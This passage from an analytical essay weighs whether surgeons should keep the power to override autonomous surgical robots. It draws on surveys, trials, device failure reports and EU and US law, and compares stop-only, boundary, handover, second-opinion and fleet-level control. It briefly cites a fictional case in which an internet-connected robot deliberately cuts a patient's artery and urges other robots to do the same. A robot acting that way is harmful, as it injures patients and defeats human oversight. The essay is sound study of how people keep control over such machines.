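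Another conflict arises when a robot can plan and act faster than a person can follow. Patients might then benefit if the robot went ahead by default and the surgeon had only a brief chance to veto. For some emergencies, such as a burst aneurysm, Ficuciello and colleagues consider removing the veto too. They propose a new level between 3 and 4, "restricted unconditional autonomy", at which a robot would plan and carry out a limited task without anyone's permission. No robot had reached this level when they wrote, and they describe the question as speculative. Ficuciello, Hamedani and Tamburrini again noted the possible tension between human control and the patient's good in *Meaningful human control of increasingly autonomous robots for surgery* (2024).

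So even these defenders of human control would consider giving it up if patients benefited enough, which means they disagree with premise 4 less than they first appear to. But they would do so only in an emergency and for a strictly limited task, while under premise 4, humans would give up control whenever that made patients safer.

Other writers use the term "meaningful human control" more loosely. Hille, Hummel and Braun (2023), in *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?*, reviewed 42 texts that apply the idea to health and found that 28 of them devoted only one or two paragraphs to it. They concluded that there was not yet a robust concept of it in health.

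The vagueness matters because one influential version of meaningful human control may not require a supervisor at all. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven require that a system respond to the relevant human reasons, and that its behaviour be traceable to at least one person involved in designing or using it who understands what it can do. That person could be an engineer who never enters the operating theatre. A robot without a stop button might therefore still meet their conditions. It would not meet those of Ficuciello and colleagues, except perhaps if its designers had restricted it to a very limited task.

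### Blame without control

A surgeon who is nominally in charge of a robot may be blamed for harm they had little power to prevent. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water, so they shut off emergency pumps that had started automatically, and more than a third of the reactor's uranium core melted. Early news reports blamed human error, but the control room had no direct indicator of how much cooling water was in a crucial tank, and the reading the operators relied on misled them.

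Opponents of human override could cite the same accident, since a journalist who covered it said the plant "would have saved itself" if the operators had left it alone. The override did great harm, but the people who designed the control room had also made a sound decision very difficult. A surgeon who can see a robot's movements but not what caused them could face a similar difficulty.

Elish also discusses a self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 with a safety driver at the wheel. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. A supervisor sometimes deserves a share of the blame, even in a case like this that looks like a moral crumple zone. US investigators found that the driver had been looking at a phone and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe by paying attention.

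In *Autonomous surgical robotic systems and the liability dilemma*, Jamjoom, Jamjoom and colleagues (2022) tested how the public assigns blame. They asked 2,191 people in 78 countries to read five short stories in which a patient comes to harm and choose who was most responsible in each, which produced 10,955 answers.

| What happened | What the robot did | Blamed most often |
|---|---|---|
| A surgeon operating from another country cut a major blood vessel | Followed the surgeon's movements | The surgeon (67.6%) |
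| A robotic telescope misinformed the surgeon, who cut a vessel | Supplied information | The manufacturer (69.6%) |
| A screw injured the spinal cord although the surgeon had programmed the robot correctly | Carried out the surgeon's plan | The manufacturer (63.4%) |
| A hip replacement went as planned but left the patient in worse pain | Planned and performed the operation | The surgeon (45.6%) |
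| A robot using a technique it had invented could not manage a complication | Made all the decisions | The manufacturer (36.7%), then the surgeon (33.4%) |

In the last story, a third of participants blamed the surgeon, even though Jamjoom and colleagues classed every decision as the robot's. They see this as support for Elish's idea, but the surgeon had referred the patient for the robot's operation, so some participants may have been blaming the referral. The researchers recruited participants through social networks and a website that paid them a dollar each. Everyone had to pick a single party, although some commented that several were responsible.

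No pair of stories differed only in whether the surgeon could stop the robot. The survey therefore can't show how much blame comes from having an override, or whether removing it would protect surgeons. It does suggest that surgeons could still be blamed without one.

People seem readier to excuse the doctor when told plainly that the doctor had no control. In *Robotic surgery*, a 2024 survey, 61.8% of respondents blamed the manufacturer for a freak malfunction "outside of the doctor's control". For *Cautious optimism* (2025), Townsend, Hodge and colleagues interviewed or surveyed 20 people in the UK about medical AI more generally. Participants thought responsibility for dealing with its harms was shared but lay mainly with regulators.

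The crumple-zone argument is a good objection to closing the responsibility gap by putting a surgeon beside every robot. If the robot moves too fast for the surgeon to react, it is unfair to hold the surgeon responsible for its errors. But it doesn't follow that hospitals should remove the surgeon's override. They could keep it and slow the robot down, show the surgeon what the robot is about to do, or stop blaming surgeons for errors they could not have caught.

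### What patients want from the surgeon

*Patients’ perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery* (Wu, Varnado and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed recent evidence about patients. Between April and July 2025, the researchers interviewed 50 adults who had had surgery at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Twenty-three of them knew that a robot had been used in an earlier operation.

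Of the 50 people surveyed, 56% were "quite a bit" or "extremely" willing to have an operation with a robot that did some of the work by itself. Because the sample was small, the true figure among similar patients could be from about 42% to 70%. Forty-three percent were willing to let the robot control the instruments, but only 14% were willing to let it make decisions that could leave the patient disabled.

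All 50 participants expected the surgeon to be physically present, even if the robot did the operating. They wanted the surgeon to stay involved throughout, oversee decisions, adapt to anything unexpected and step in if necessary. Nearly all wanted the surgeon to have a high level of control over every part of the operation. They also wanted to be told about the robot beforehand and to be able to opt out. When asked what information they would need, 98% wanted to know how the surgical team would use the robot, and 74% wanted to know how the surgeon would deal with a system failure.

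Many of their reasons concerned safety. They worried about glitches, power cuts and hackers, and feared that surgeons who relied on robots would lose the skill to take over. One 40-year-old woman would ride in an autonomous car but wanted a human making the final decision while she was under anaesthetic. Others mentioned empathy and a personal bond with the surgeon, which reducing the robot's error rate would not provide. Some also saw advantages in robots, especially that they don't get tired.

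Wu and colleagues asked about semi-autonomous robots but did not offer patients a choice between a supervised robot and a safer unsupervised one. Patients who want a surgeon there to prevent mistakes might change their minds if they learned that surgeons caused more harm than they prevented. Those who want a familiar person nearby probably would not, but a surgeon could keep them company without having a stop button.

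### Choosing or refusing an unsupervised robot

Suppose that, in 10,000 operations, a robot seriously injures five patients when a surgeon can override it and three when nobody can. Some well-informed patients would choose the lower risk. Others might reasonably accept two more injuries in 10,000 in return for knowing that a person could step in. Under Premise 4, only the first choice is acceptable, because safety is the only consideration.

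Patients may refuse treatment altogether, so they may also refuse a robot, but they usually can't insist on a particular alternative. Surgeons don't have to operate in a way they consider harmful, and a hospital with only unsupervised robots could offer nothing else. The right to refuse would then be of little use to patients who couldn't get surgery elsewhere.

Consent alone does not entitle a patient to an unsupervised robot. The device must also be legal, and someone must explain its risks. Ficuciello and colleagues say that patients may need to know what power the surgeon has to override an autonomous robot, especially while there is little evidence of how it behaves. If a patient agrees to "robotic surgery" assuming that a surgeon can stop the robot, that consent does not cover a robot that nobody can stop.

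Ficuciello and colleagues would consider removing the surgeon's veto in certain emergencies, but these are also when patients are least able to choose. Someone with a burst aneurysm, for example, may be unconscious. Doctors must then act in the patient's interests unless they know of an earlier refusal, so evidence about safety matters more than it does in a planned operation. But doctors can't be sure that the patient would have accepted a robot that a surgeon couldn't override.

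Patients can also withdraw consent partway through a procedure, as in the earlier cataract example, and continuing would then generally be unlawful unless stopping put them in danger. This is a reason to keep some human override even if the robot never made a technical mistake, but it justifies only the power to stop the procedure on the patient's behalf.

### What European law requires

The most explicit rule on human override is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively while those systems are in use. The Act classes most medical devices that use AI as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand the system's output, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard, override or reverse the output. They must also be able to interrupt the system with a "stop" button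 or something similar that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

A surgical robot with no override would be hard to reconcile with that list. But the Act requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", and the stated aim of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. If good trials showed that a stop button injured more patients than it saved, a manufacturer could argue that requiring one defeated the purpose of the rule. A regulator could answer that the purpose also includes protecting fundamental rights, such as a patient's right to withdraw consent. No court seems to have decided the point.

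A robot that finished sealing an artery before stopping would arguably comply better with a requirement to stop "in a safe state" than one that stopped immediately and left the artery open.

These requirements don't yet apply to medical devices. The EU delayed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The law firm Arthur Cox's *Medtech Regulatory and Compliance* gives 2 August 2028 as the new compliance date for most medical devices that use AI, a year later than originally planned.

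In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a category largely exempt from the Act, but the Council and Parliament decided against this in May 2026, as Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences* reports. The amended Act still lets the Commission limit particular requirements where medical device law protects people equally well. The EU is also revising its device law, and in *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, Taylor Wessing expected that revision to become the main forum for deciding how the two sets of rules fit together. The version of Article 14 that eventually applies to medical robots could therefore differ from today's.

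Until 2028, manufacturers must still satisfy the existing device law. It puts closed-loop systems, which measure a patient's condition and adjust treatment automatically, in its highest risk class, along with automated external defibrillators. These devices face stricter scrutiny before sale, but the law does not ban machines that treat people without human approval.

### What American law requires

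The United States seems to have no general rule like Article 14. The FDA judges whether each device is safe and effective for its intended use, and it has already cleared the bionic pancreas, whose users can't change a dose. Its nonbinding 2023 guidance on closed-loop devices recommends that manufacturers plan a fallback for when the automatic control fails. A company that wanted to sell a surgical robot without an override would mainly have to persuade the agency with evidence.

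Federal rules define a prescription device as one that is safe to use only under the supervision of a licensed practitioner, and a surgical robot would surely be one. But this supervision does not have to include the power to stop every action. An implantable defibrillator is also a prescription device, and the cardiologist is usually elsewhere when it delivers a shock.

States, not the FDA, decide who may practise medicine, and they license people. A surgeon who recommended the robot, obtained consent and remained responsible for the patient could probably work within those laws even without a way to stop it. A hospital that ran the robot with no clinician at all would have much more trouble complying, because it would be unclear who was practising medicine.

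States can relax these rules to let machines do work previously reserved for licensed professionals. In January 2026, Utah announced a trial in which software from the company Doctronic renews some prescriptions without a doctor approving each one, though this is a much simpler task than removing a gallbladder.

American liability law could create its own responsibility gap. The "learned intermediary" doctrine, as Jamjoom and colleagues call it, gives a manufacturer some protection from patients' claims if it has properly warned the doctor about a device's risks. That defence might weaken without a supervising surgeon, although the doctor who recommended the robot could still count as the intermediary.

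Manufacturers have another defence that doesn't depend on a doctor. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court ruled that patients generally can't sue under state law over the safety of a device that has passed the FDA's strictest review, unless the company broke federal requirements. A high-risk robot without a supervisor might well have to go through that review. An injured patient could then have no surgeon to sue and little recourse against the manufacturer, leaving only the hospital. Congress could change the law to close this gap without first settling whether machines can be blamed.

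### Objections that better results would not answer

Doctors' organisations mostly want a physician to stay in charge. The World Medical Association and the American Medical Association prefer the term "augmented intelligence", which implies that AI should assist doctors. But the American association's policy specifies who should be liable for autonomous AI, so it evidently expects some systems to work without a doctor's approval. Doctors also have an interest in the outcome, since a robot that needs no supervisor could take work from them. That is a reason to ask what evidence would change their position, though it doesn't make them wrong.

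Jones and Bramstedt (2026) argue in *The Bot is Up!* that a surgeon must be able to override or stop the robot at all times, but only "for now", as a precaution. Jones is a surgeon, and Bramstedt is head of bioethics at the drug company Roche. In one of their fictional cases, a robot connected to the internet deliberately cuts a major artery and vein during a hernia repair and encourages other robots to do the same, endangering more than 50,000 patients. The case is far-fetched, but it reflects a worry about safety that strong evidence of the robots' security would weaken.

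Jones and Bramstedt also want the surgeon to be ultimately accountable for the operation. If a robot cut the artery in half a second, the surgeon would have to answer under their rule for a cut that no human could have stopped. Elish's criticism applies to that part of their proposal even if they are right about the override.

In his message for the 2026 World Day of Peace, Pope Leo XIV criticised the delegation of life-and-death decisions in war to machines. Someone who extended his objection from war to medicine could oppose using an unsupervised robot even if they accepted that it would save lives.

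How much this principle would rule out in surgery depends on what counts as a life-and-death decision. Whether to operate on a frail 90-year-old is clearly such a decision, and a surgeon could make it with the patient before any robot was switched on. Where to put the next stitch usually isn't one. Clipping a bleeding artery falls somewhere between the two, so a defender of the principle would have to say whether it is enough for people to choose the robot and review its results, or whether someone must be able to stop it while it is operating.

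## Arrangements between full human control and none

A hospital has options between a surgeon who can take over at any moment and a robot that nobody can stop. It could let the surgeon halt the robot but not steer it, or put limits on the surgeon's own instruments. It could give the robot authority only in situations that resemble its tests, or have a second surgeon settle disagreements. It could also leave each operation to the robot and have people control the fleet as a whole. These arrangements address different premises of the argument for removing the human, and they fail in different ways.

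### Stopping without steering

If surgeons have only a stop button, they can halt the robot but can't redirect its instruments. This mainly addresses premise 2, because the most damaging needless interventions are probably those where a surgeon replaces a sound action with a worse one. A needless stop only delays the operation, provided the robot has a safe state.

The safe state can change from one second to the next. Suppose the robot has pushed a curved needle halfway through the bowel wall. Holding the needle rigidly could tear the bowel when the patient breathes, and letting go could leave a sharp point loose in the abdomen. The robot should probably finish the stitch, which takes a second or two, and then wait. If the robot has instead gripped a torn artery but not yet clipped it, it can wait for a while with its jaws closed, but opening them would restart the bleeding. If it hasn't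 gripped the artery yet, no way of stopping is safe.

Safety standards for industrial machines distinguish between cutting the power immediately, stopping the machine before cutting the power, and stopping it with the power left on. A robot gripping an artery might need to keep its power, but that could leave faulty software controlling it. Brakes that hold the jaws closed without power would solve this problem for a robot gripping an artery, but not for one using a needle.

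Even robots that surgeons guide by hand sometimes stop at the wrong time or fail to stop. *Failure modes of robotic-assisted arthroplasty platforms in Australia* (Rowe and Rowe, 2026) covers 140 reports that Australia's device regulator received about joint-replacement robots up to the end of 2025. Forty-five concerned the Mako, a robotic arm that holds the surgeon's saw. In two of those, the arm locked during a cut. One report describes an arm that locked inside the patient's joint and again after a restart, so the team had to recalibrate it and repeat the cut. In another case, a rotating cutter came off its motor and kept spinning, which damaged the thigh bone. Switching off the motor would probably not have prevented the damage.

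During knee surgery, the surgeon can usually wait while someone restarts the robot, but a robotic arm that locked in the abdomen next to a bleeding vessel could block the surgeon's way to it.

A stop-only rule also prevents helpful corrections, such as the operator's adjustments to the STAR robot's stitches in pigs. With only a stop button, the operator would have had to let the robot retry the stitch or abandon it. In the override inequality, the rule lowers both *L*, the harm of a needless intervention, and *G*, the harm averted by catching an error. It helps only if *L* falls proportionally more than *G*.

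### Boundaries on the surgeon

The Mako system for knee replacement restricts the surgeon instead of the robot. *Pitfalls with the MAKO Robotic-Arm-Assisted Total Knee Arthroplasty* (Dretakis and Koutserimpas, 2024) describes the procedure, in which the team first plans the cuts on a three-dimensional model of the knee made from a CT scan. The surgeon pins trackers to the thigh and shin bones and touches 40 points on each bone with a probe so that the software can match the model to the leg. The surgeon then guides the saw by hand, while the robotic arm keeps it inside the planned zone. If the knee moves too much, the saw stops.

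This arrangement shows that premise 1 can be true of one decision and false of another. The machine may be better at locating the edge of the planned cut, while the surgeon is better at deciding whether the plan still makes sense. Each can control the part it does better. The boundary also limits how much damage a surgeon can do by intervening, which weakens premise 2.

Trials have found that such robots are more precise, but the benefit to patients is less clear. An early version called Acrobot was more accurate and slightly slower than conventional surgery in a randomised trial of 27 patients, according to The Engineer's *Robot knee surgery more accurate*. The largest trial of the Mako, RACER-Knee, involved 33 surgeons and 339 patients at ten British hospitals. The University of Warwick's *Robotic assisted knee replacement gives the same patient outcomes* reports that the robotic operations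 were more precise but took 10.5 minutes longer and cost about £950 more.

A year later, patients treated with the robot scored no better than those treated without it on a measure of how far people can forget about their artificial joint in daily life. The averages were 49.2 with the robot and 50.2 without it (HealthDay, 2026). After statistical adjustment, the robot's true effect could plausibly be anything from 7.5 points worse to 4.5 points better. Sixteen patients in each group had a serious adverse event.

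The trial surprised some people who had read the earlier research. *Robotic-assisted total knee arthroplasty with MAKO is associated with improved functional outcomes* (Sodhi, Eaton-Brown and colleagues, 2025), a review that pooled previous studies, had reached a more favourable conclusion. Both surgeons who led RACER-Knee co-authored that review.

RACER-Knee compared the whole robotic system with ordinary instruments, so it can't show what the boundary alone contributes. It was also too small to detect a change in rare disasters, such as cutting the artery behind the knee, which a boundary might prevent. The best evidence for that kind of protection comes from cadaver studies cited in *Robotic systems in total knee arthroplasty*, in which robotic operations did less damage to ligaments and other soft tissue. Still, the trial is a reason not to measure premise 1 by precision, since a robot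 can make fewer technical errors than a surgeon without making patients better off.

A boundary in the wrong place is dangerous because the surgeon may trust it. Nine of the 45 Mako reports that Rowe and Rowe examined described cuts beyond the planned limits, including some that went 1.5 to 3 mm too deep with the boundary switched on. In another case, staff had assigned the scan to the wrong side of the body, but they noticed before cutting. Dretakis and Koutserimpas warn that if a tracker works loose after the first cuts, the later ones will be less accurate. They also advise surgeons to watch the knee as well as the screen, because the Mako recognises only bone and a surgeon can cut a ligament while staying inside the boundary.

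Soft tissue would make this harder. A boundary around the main bile duct would have to follow the duct as the surgeon pulled on the gallbladder. If the boundary lagged behind, it could leave the duct exposed and stop the surgeon from cutting where it was safe.

### Authority within a tested range

A hospital could also let the robot decide in familiar situations and hand over to the surgeon in unfamiliar ones. This answers premise 3, because the robot would detect many of its own errors and the surgeon would not have to watch every movement. But the robot has to detect when a situation is unlike those it was tested in.

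*Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (Thompson, Koe and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that pulls a piece of meat into a target shape and asks a person to take the controls when it seems likely to fail. Its software contains five neural networks that learned from the same simulated examples but started from different random settings. Each network proposes a movement, and the robot makes the average one. The amount of disagreement between the networks was a poor predictor of failure, although the researchers had expected it to be higher when the robot was about to fail. The change in disagreement after the first movement was a much better predictor. A sharp fall usually meant the robot would succeed, so it asked for help only when disagreement didn't fall sharply.

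The robot needed such a check outside its range. It succeeded in all 20 trials within that range but in only 1 of 15 outside it, where its grip was poor, the piece of tissue was unfamiliar or the shape needed several movements in sequence. In 40 further trials on chicken and beef, it would have failed 21 times without help. It asked for help in 19 of those 21 trials (90%) and asked needlessly in 4 of the other 19 (21%). With a person finishing the task when asked, only two trials failed. With a stricter check, the robot missed only one failure but asked needlessly nine times.

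The robot was much better at catching its own errors than the surgeons in the STITCHES experiment were at catching bad AI suggestions, and its rate of needless interventions was similar. But this robot failed in about half its trials. On a robot that rarely failed, a check with the same rates would produce mostly false alarms. If a robot would fail in 1% of 10,000 steps, it would ask for help about 90 times when it needed help and about 2,080 times when it didn't. Surgeons who learned that 96% of its requests were false alarms might start to ignore them, as doctors do with drug alerts.

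The check also needs recalibrating for new tasks. When Thompson and colleagues tried a two-armed task, a threshold based on the instrument's position triggered requests for help in seven of ten trials, although only one needed it. A threshold based on rotation triggered a single request, in the trial that needed help. Disagreement between networks also wouldn't reveal every mistake, because networks that learned from the same examples could all pick the wrong duct.

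How much warning the surgeon needs depends on whether the robot can wait. Thompson and colleagues' robot checks itself after one movement, while the tissue is still intact, so a person could take several minutes to respond. They did not measure people's response times and left detailed study of handovers to later work.

The warning matters most at a step that the robot can't safely interrupt. Suppose sealing an artery takes 15 seconds, and a surgeon needs 20 seconds to look up, understand the situation and take the controls. If the robot detects a problem five seconds after starting, the artery will bleed for 20 seconds before the surgeon can take over. The robot should therefore check its range before it starts to seal, and the surgeon should already be at the controls, because a surgeon in another room would need far more than 20 seconds.

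Guptasarma and Kennedy (2023), in *Considerations for the Control Design of Augmentative Robots*, propose a rule for when the person or the machine should have control. It covers machines that extend a person's abilities, such as artificial limbs and remotely operated surgical robots. If the person has the time and information to respond, the machine should do as they direct. Otherwise it should act like a reflex and do what the person would have wanted on reflection. Surgical robots already work this way when they filter out the tremor in a surgeon's hands, which the surgeon would not want passed on to the instruments.

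*Six Interventions for the Responsible and Ethical Implementation of Medical AI Agents* (Bisson, Voelker and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different rule for software that makes clinical decisions. Under this rule, a person steps in when a decision crosses a preset threshold, for example because it is risky or irreversible. The two rules conflict when an artery suddenly bleeds, because clipping it is irreversible and there is no time to ask a person. A hospital would have to decide beforehand which rule took priority. The reflex rule seems better here, but only if the robot can reliably tell the artery from the bile duct beside it.

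Handing over only the hardest moments would also worsen skill loss, because the surgeon would get little practice on the easy ones.

### A second opinion on disagreements

When doctor and machine disagree, someone else could decide. The philosophers Kempt and Nagel propose such a rule for diagnosis in *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* (2021). The doctor may proceed if the software confirms the diagnosis, but another doctor has to break the tie if it doesn't. Hospitals would benefit from the software's speed and accuracy without having to treat it as responsible for anything. Because doctors might look at the software's answer first and then find reasons to agree with it, Kempt and Nagel suggest software that responds only after the doctor has committed to a diagnosis.

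Jongsma and Sand (2022) object in *Agree to disagree* that agreement needs checking too. A doctor and a program can reach the same wrong answer, perhaps for different reasons, and the program can't explain its reasons. If a disagreement calls for another doctor, so does an agreement, and then the software saves no time. This objection matters for surgery, where the most dangerous error may be one that surgeon and robot share. But it doesn't show that the rule is useless, because disagreement is still evidence that at least one of them is wrong.

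The rule would mainly answer premise 2, by filtering out needless interventions. In the earlier worked example, a robot with a 1% error rate made 10,000 decisions, and its supervisor caught 60 errors and interrupted 198 sound actions. If each objection only paused the robot, and a second surgeon of equal ability judged each case independently, that surgeon would uphold 36 of the 60 correct objections and only about 4 of the 198 mistaken ones.

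| Robot's error rate | Harm of a missed error | Net benefit with one surgeon | Net benefit with a second opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | *G* = *L* | −138 | +32 |
| 1% | *G* = 10*L* | +402 | +356 |
| 0.1% | *G* = 10*L* | −140 | +32 |

In the first and last rows, a second opinion turns a harmful override into a useful one. In the middle row, two surgeons do slightly worse than one because the second wrongly dismisses 24 good objections. The table leaves out any harm from pausing. If each pause did a sixth as much harm as a needless intervention, those gains would disappear. Two surgeons watching the same video are also unlikely to judge independently. If the second always agreed with the first, the rule would only add delay.

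In *I'm afraid I can't let you do that, Doctor*, Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel (2022) later separated conflicts caused by errors from real disagreements, using examples from breast cancer. In one, a doctor copies the patient's previous treatment wrongly. In another, the machine misreads an image. Both are errors, and are resolved by siding with whichever of the two is right. In a third case, doctor and machine both have reasonable grounds for different diagnoses. Only this is a real disagreement, and it is hard to settle because a machine can't exchange reasons as a colleague would. The distinction is useful afterwards, but during an operation the surgeon may not know which kind of conflict it is.

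*The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) goes further and rejects any standard rule, whether it tells doctors to defer to the machine, overrule it or ask a colleague. In its example, a 75-year-old has a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding from the gut. A program recommends a full course of blood thinners, while the doctor would rather give none and monitor the patient closely. Consulting a second doctor would take time the patient may not have, and that doctor might recommend a third option.

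They argue that the right response depends on what the disagreement is about:

- the evidence, for example because the doctor has seen how the patient looks and the program has only the scan;
- the weight of the evidence, such as how much an old bleed should count;
- values, such as how much the patient fears another bleed.

The doctor might then choose a short course of blood thinners, which neither had suggested at first. Here the disagreement has improved the decision.

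This is a good account of how doctors should treat advice, but surgery offers fewer compromises because a duct is either cut or left intact. A robot also needs a programmed response to an objection, even if that response is only to wait. The distinction between types of disagreement could still help hospitals write rules for these responses. The surgeon and patient can settle disagreements about values, such as how much risk to accept, before the operation. If the surgeon and robot identify a duct differently, the robot can pause while the team injects a dye and takes another image.

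None of these arrangements works during a fast movement. A colleague watching by video might answer within a minute, which is soon enough before the first clip is placed but far too slow once an artery is open. Pozzi and colleagues quote the Montreal Declaration, a set of principles for AI, which requires a human to make the final decision on important matters "where time and circumstance permit". In surgery, the exception for lack of time could cover the most dangerous moments.

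### Controlling the fleet instead of the operation

Under fleet-level control, people approve a robot for certain operations, audit its results, and suspend or recall it if the results are bad. They keep final control over whether the robots operate, on whom and for how long, but nobody can change what a robot does during an individual operation.

Someone could accept all four premises and support this arrangement, since it gives the robot final control of each operation while keeping it under human authority. It also improves on bedside supervision in one respect, because an auditor who compares thousands of operations whose outcomes are known is less likely than a surgeon at the bedside to mistake an odd-looking movement for a dangerous one.

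The auditor still needs a source of information. Rowe and Rowe found 11 reports about one software fault in the NAVIO/Cori knee-replacement system. The software failed to warn surgeons when a planned cut risked notching the front of the thigh bone, which can lead to a fracture. The reports were spread over four official categories, including "mechanical failure", so anyone who only counted reports by category could have missed the pattern. Somebody in the operating room or at the company found the fault by noticing that the warning was missing. A robot working alone might not have reported it.

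Some faults are harder to notice. In eight of the 15 reports about an older navigation system, the screen showed a good result and no error message when the actual result was bad. Fleet control would therefore need scans and follow-up visits as well as the robots' own records. The RACER-Knee researchers plan to follow their patients for ten years, partly to see how many need more surgery.

The Australian records also show that regulators are far from being able to do this well. Companies filed 137 of the 140 reports, and health services filed the other three. Australia did not require hospitals to report such problems until March 2026. Reports rose from 16 in 2024 to 48 in 2025, but Rowe and Rowe could not calculate each robot's failure rate because nobody had reliable figures for how often hospitals used each one.

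Even a good system acts too late for some patients. Suppose a fleet performs 1,000 operations a week and a fault injures 1 patient in 500. Hospitals report a quarter of the injuries, and the regulator suspends the robot after five reports. That would take about ten weeks, and the fault would injure about 20 people in that time. If surgeons could step in and caught 60% of the errors, they would prevent 12 of those injuries, but they would also interrupt some sound operations.

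Better records would shorten the delay. Bisson and colleagues want medical AI agents to keep auditable records of their reasoning, and want regulators to test the agents in closely monitored, time-limited deployments. Jongsma and Sand want doctors to watch for declining accuracy. Both proposals concern software, but they would also suit a fleet of robots, which can record every movement. But if the robots are safer than surgeons, suspending a fleet over a false alarm sends thousands of patients back to the more dangerous option.

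### One unexpected cut

Suppose a robot is removing a gallbladder, following a plan the surgeon has approved. It clips and cuts the small duct, and then its blades move towards a band of tissue that isn't in the plan. The band could be scar tissue that the robot needs to cut to free the gallbladder, or it could be the main bile duct, which inflammation has pulled out of place. The robot signals that it is about to cut and waits five seconds, or longer if someone objects.

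| Arrangement | Who decides | If the band is scar tissue | If the band is the main bile duct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop but not steer | The surgeon decides whether to halt the robot | A needless stop causes a delay | The surgeon can save the duct, but someone may have to finish by hand |
| Boundary on the surgeon | The surgeon can take over, but the boundary limits where they cut | The surgeon may do the job more slowly | The duct is safe if the surgeon takes over and the boundary is in the right place |
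| Authority within a tested range | The robot, unless its own check tells it to hand over | The robot cuts, or asks for help needlessly | The robot injures the patient if its check misses the error |
| Second opinion | The second surgeon, if the first objects | The patient waits, and the cut probably goes ahead | A colleague may recognise the duct, or be misled by the same view |
| Fleet control | The robot | The robot cuts without delay | The robot injures the patient, and auditors may suspend the fleet later |

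If the robot gave no signal and cut within half a second instead of waiting five seconds, the surgeon could not stop it, take over or consult anyone in time. The patient would then be no better protected than under fleet control, even though the surgeon officially had more power. Only the robot's own check could still prevent the injury, because it can run before the blades close.

A hospital could also combine these arrangements. It could require the robot to pause before any cut outside the approved plan, refer the surgeon's objections to a colleague while the patient is stable, and have auditors review the recordings afterwards.
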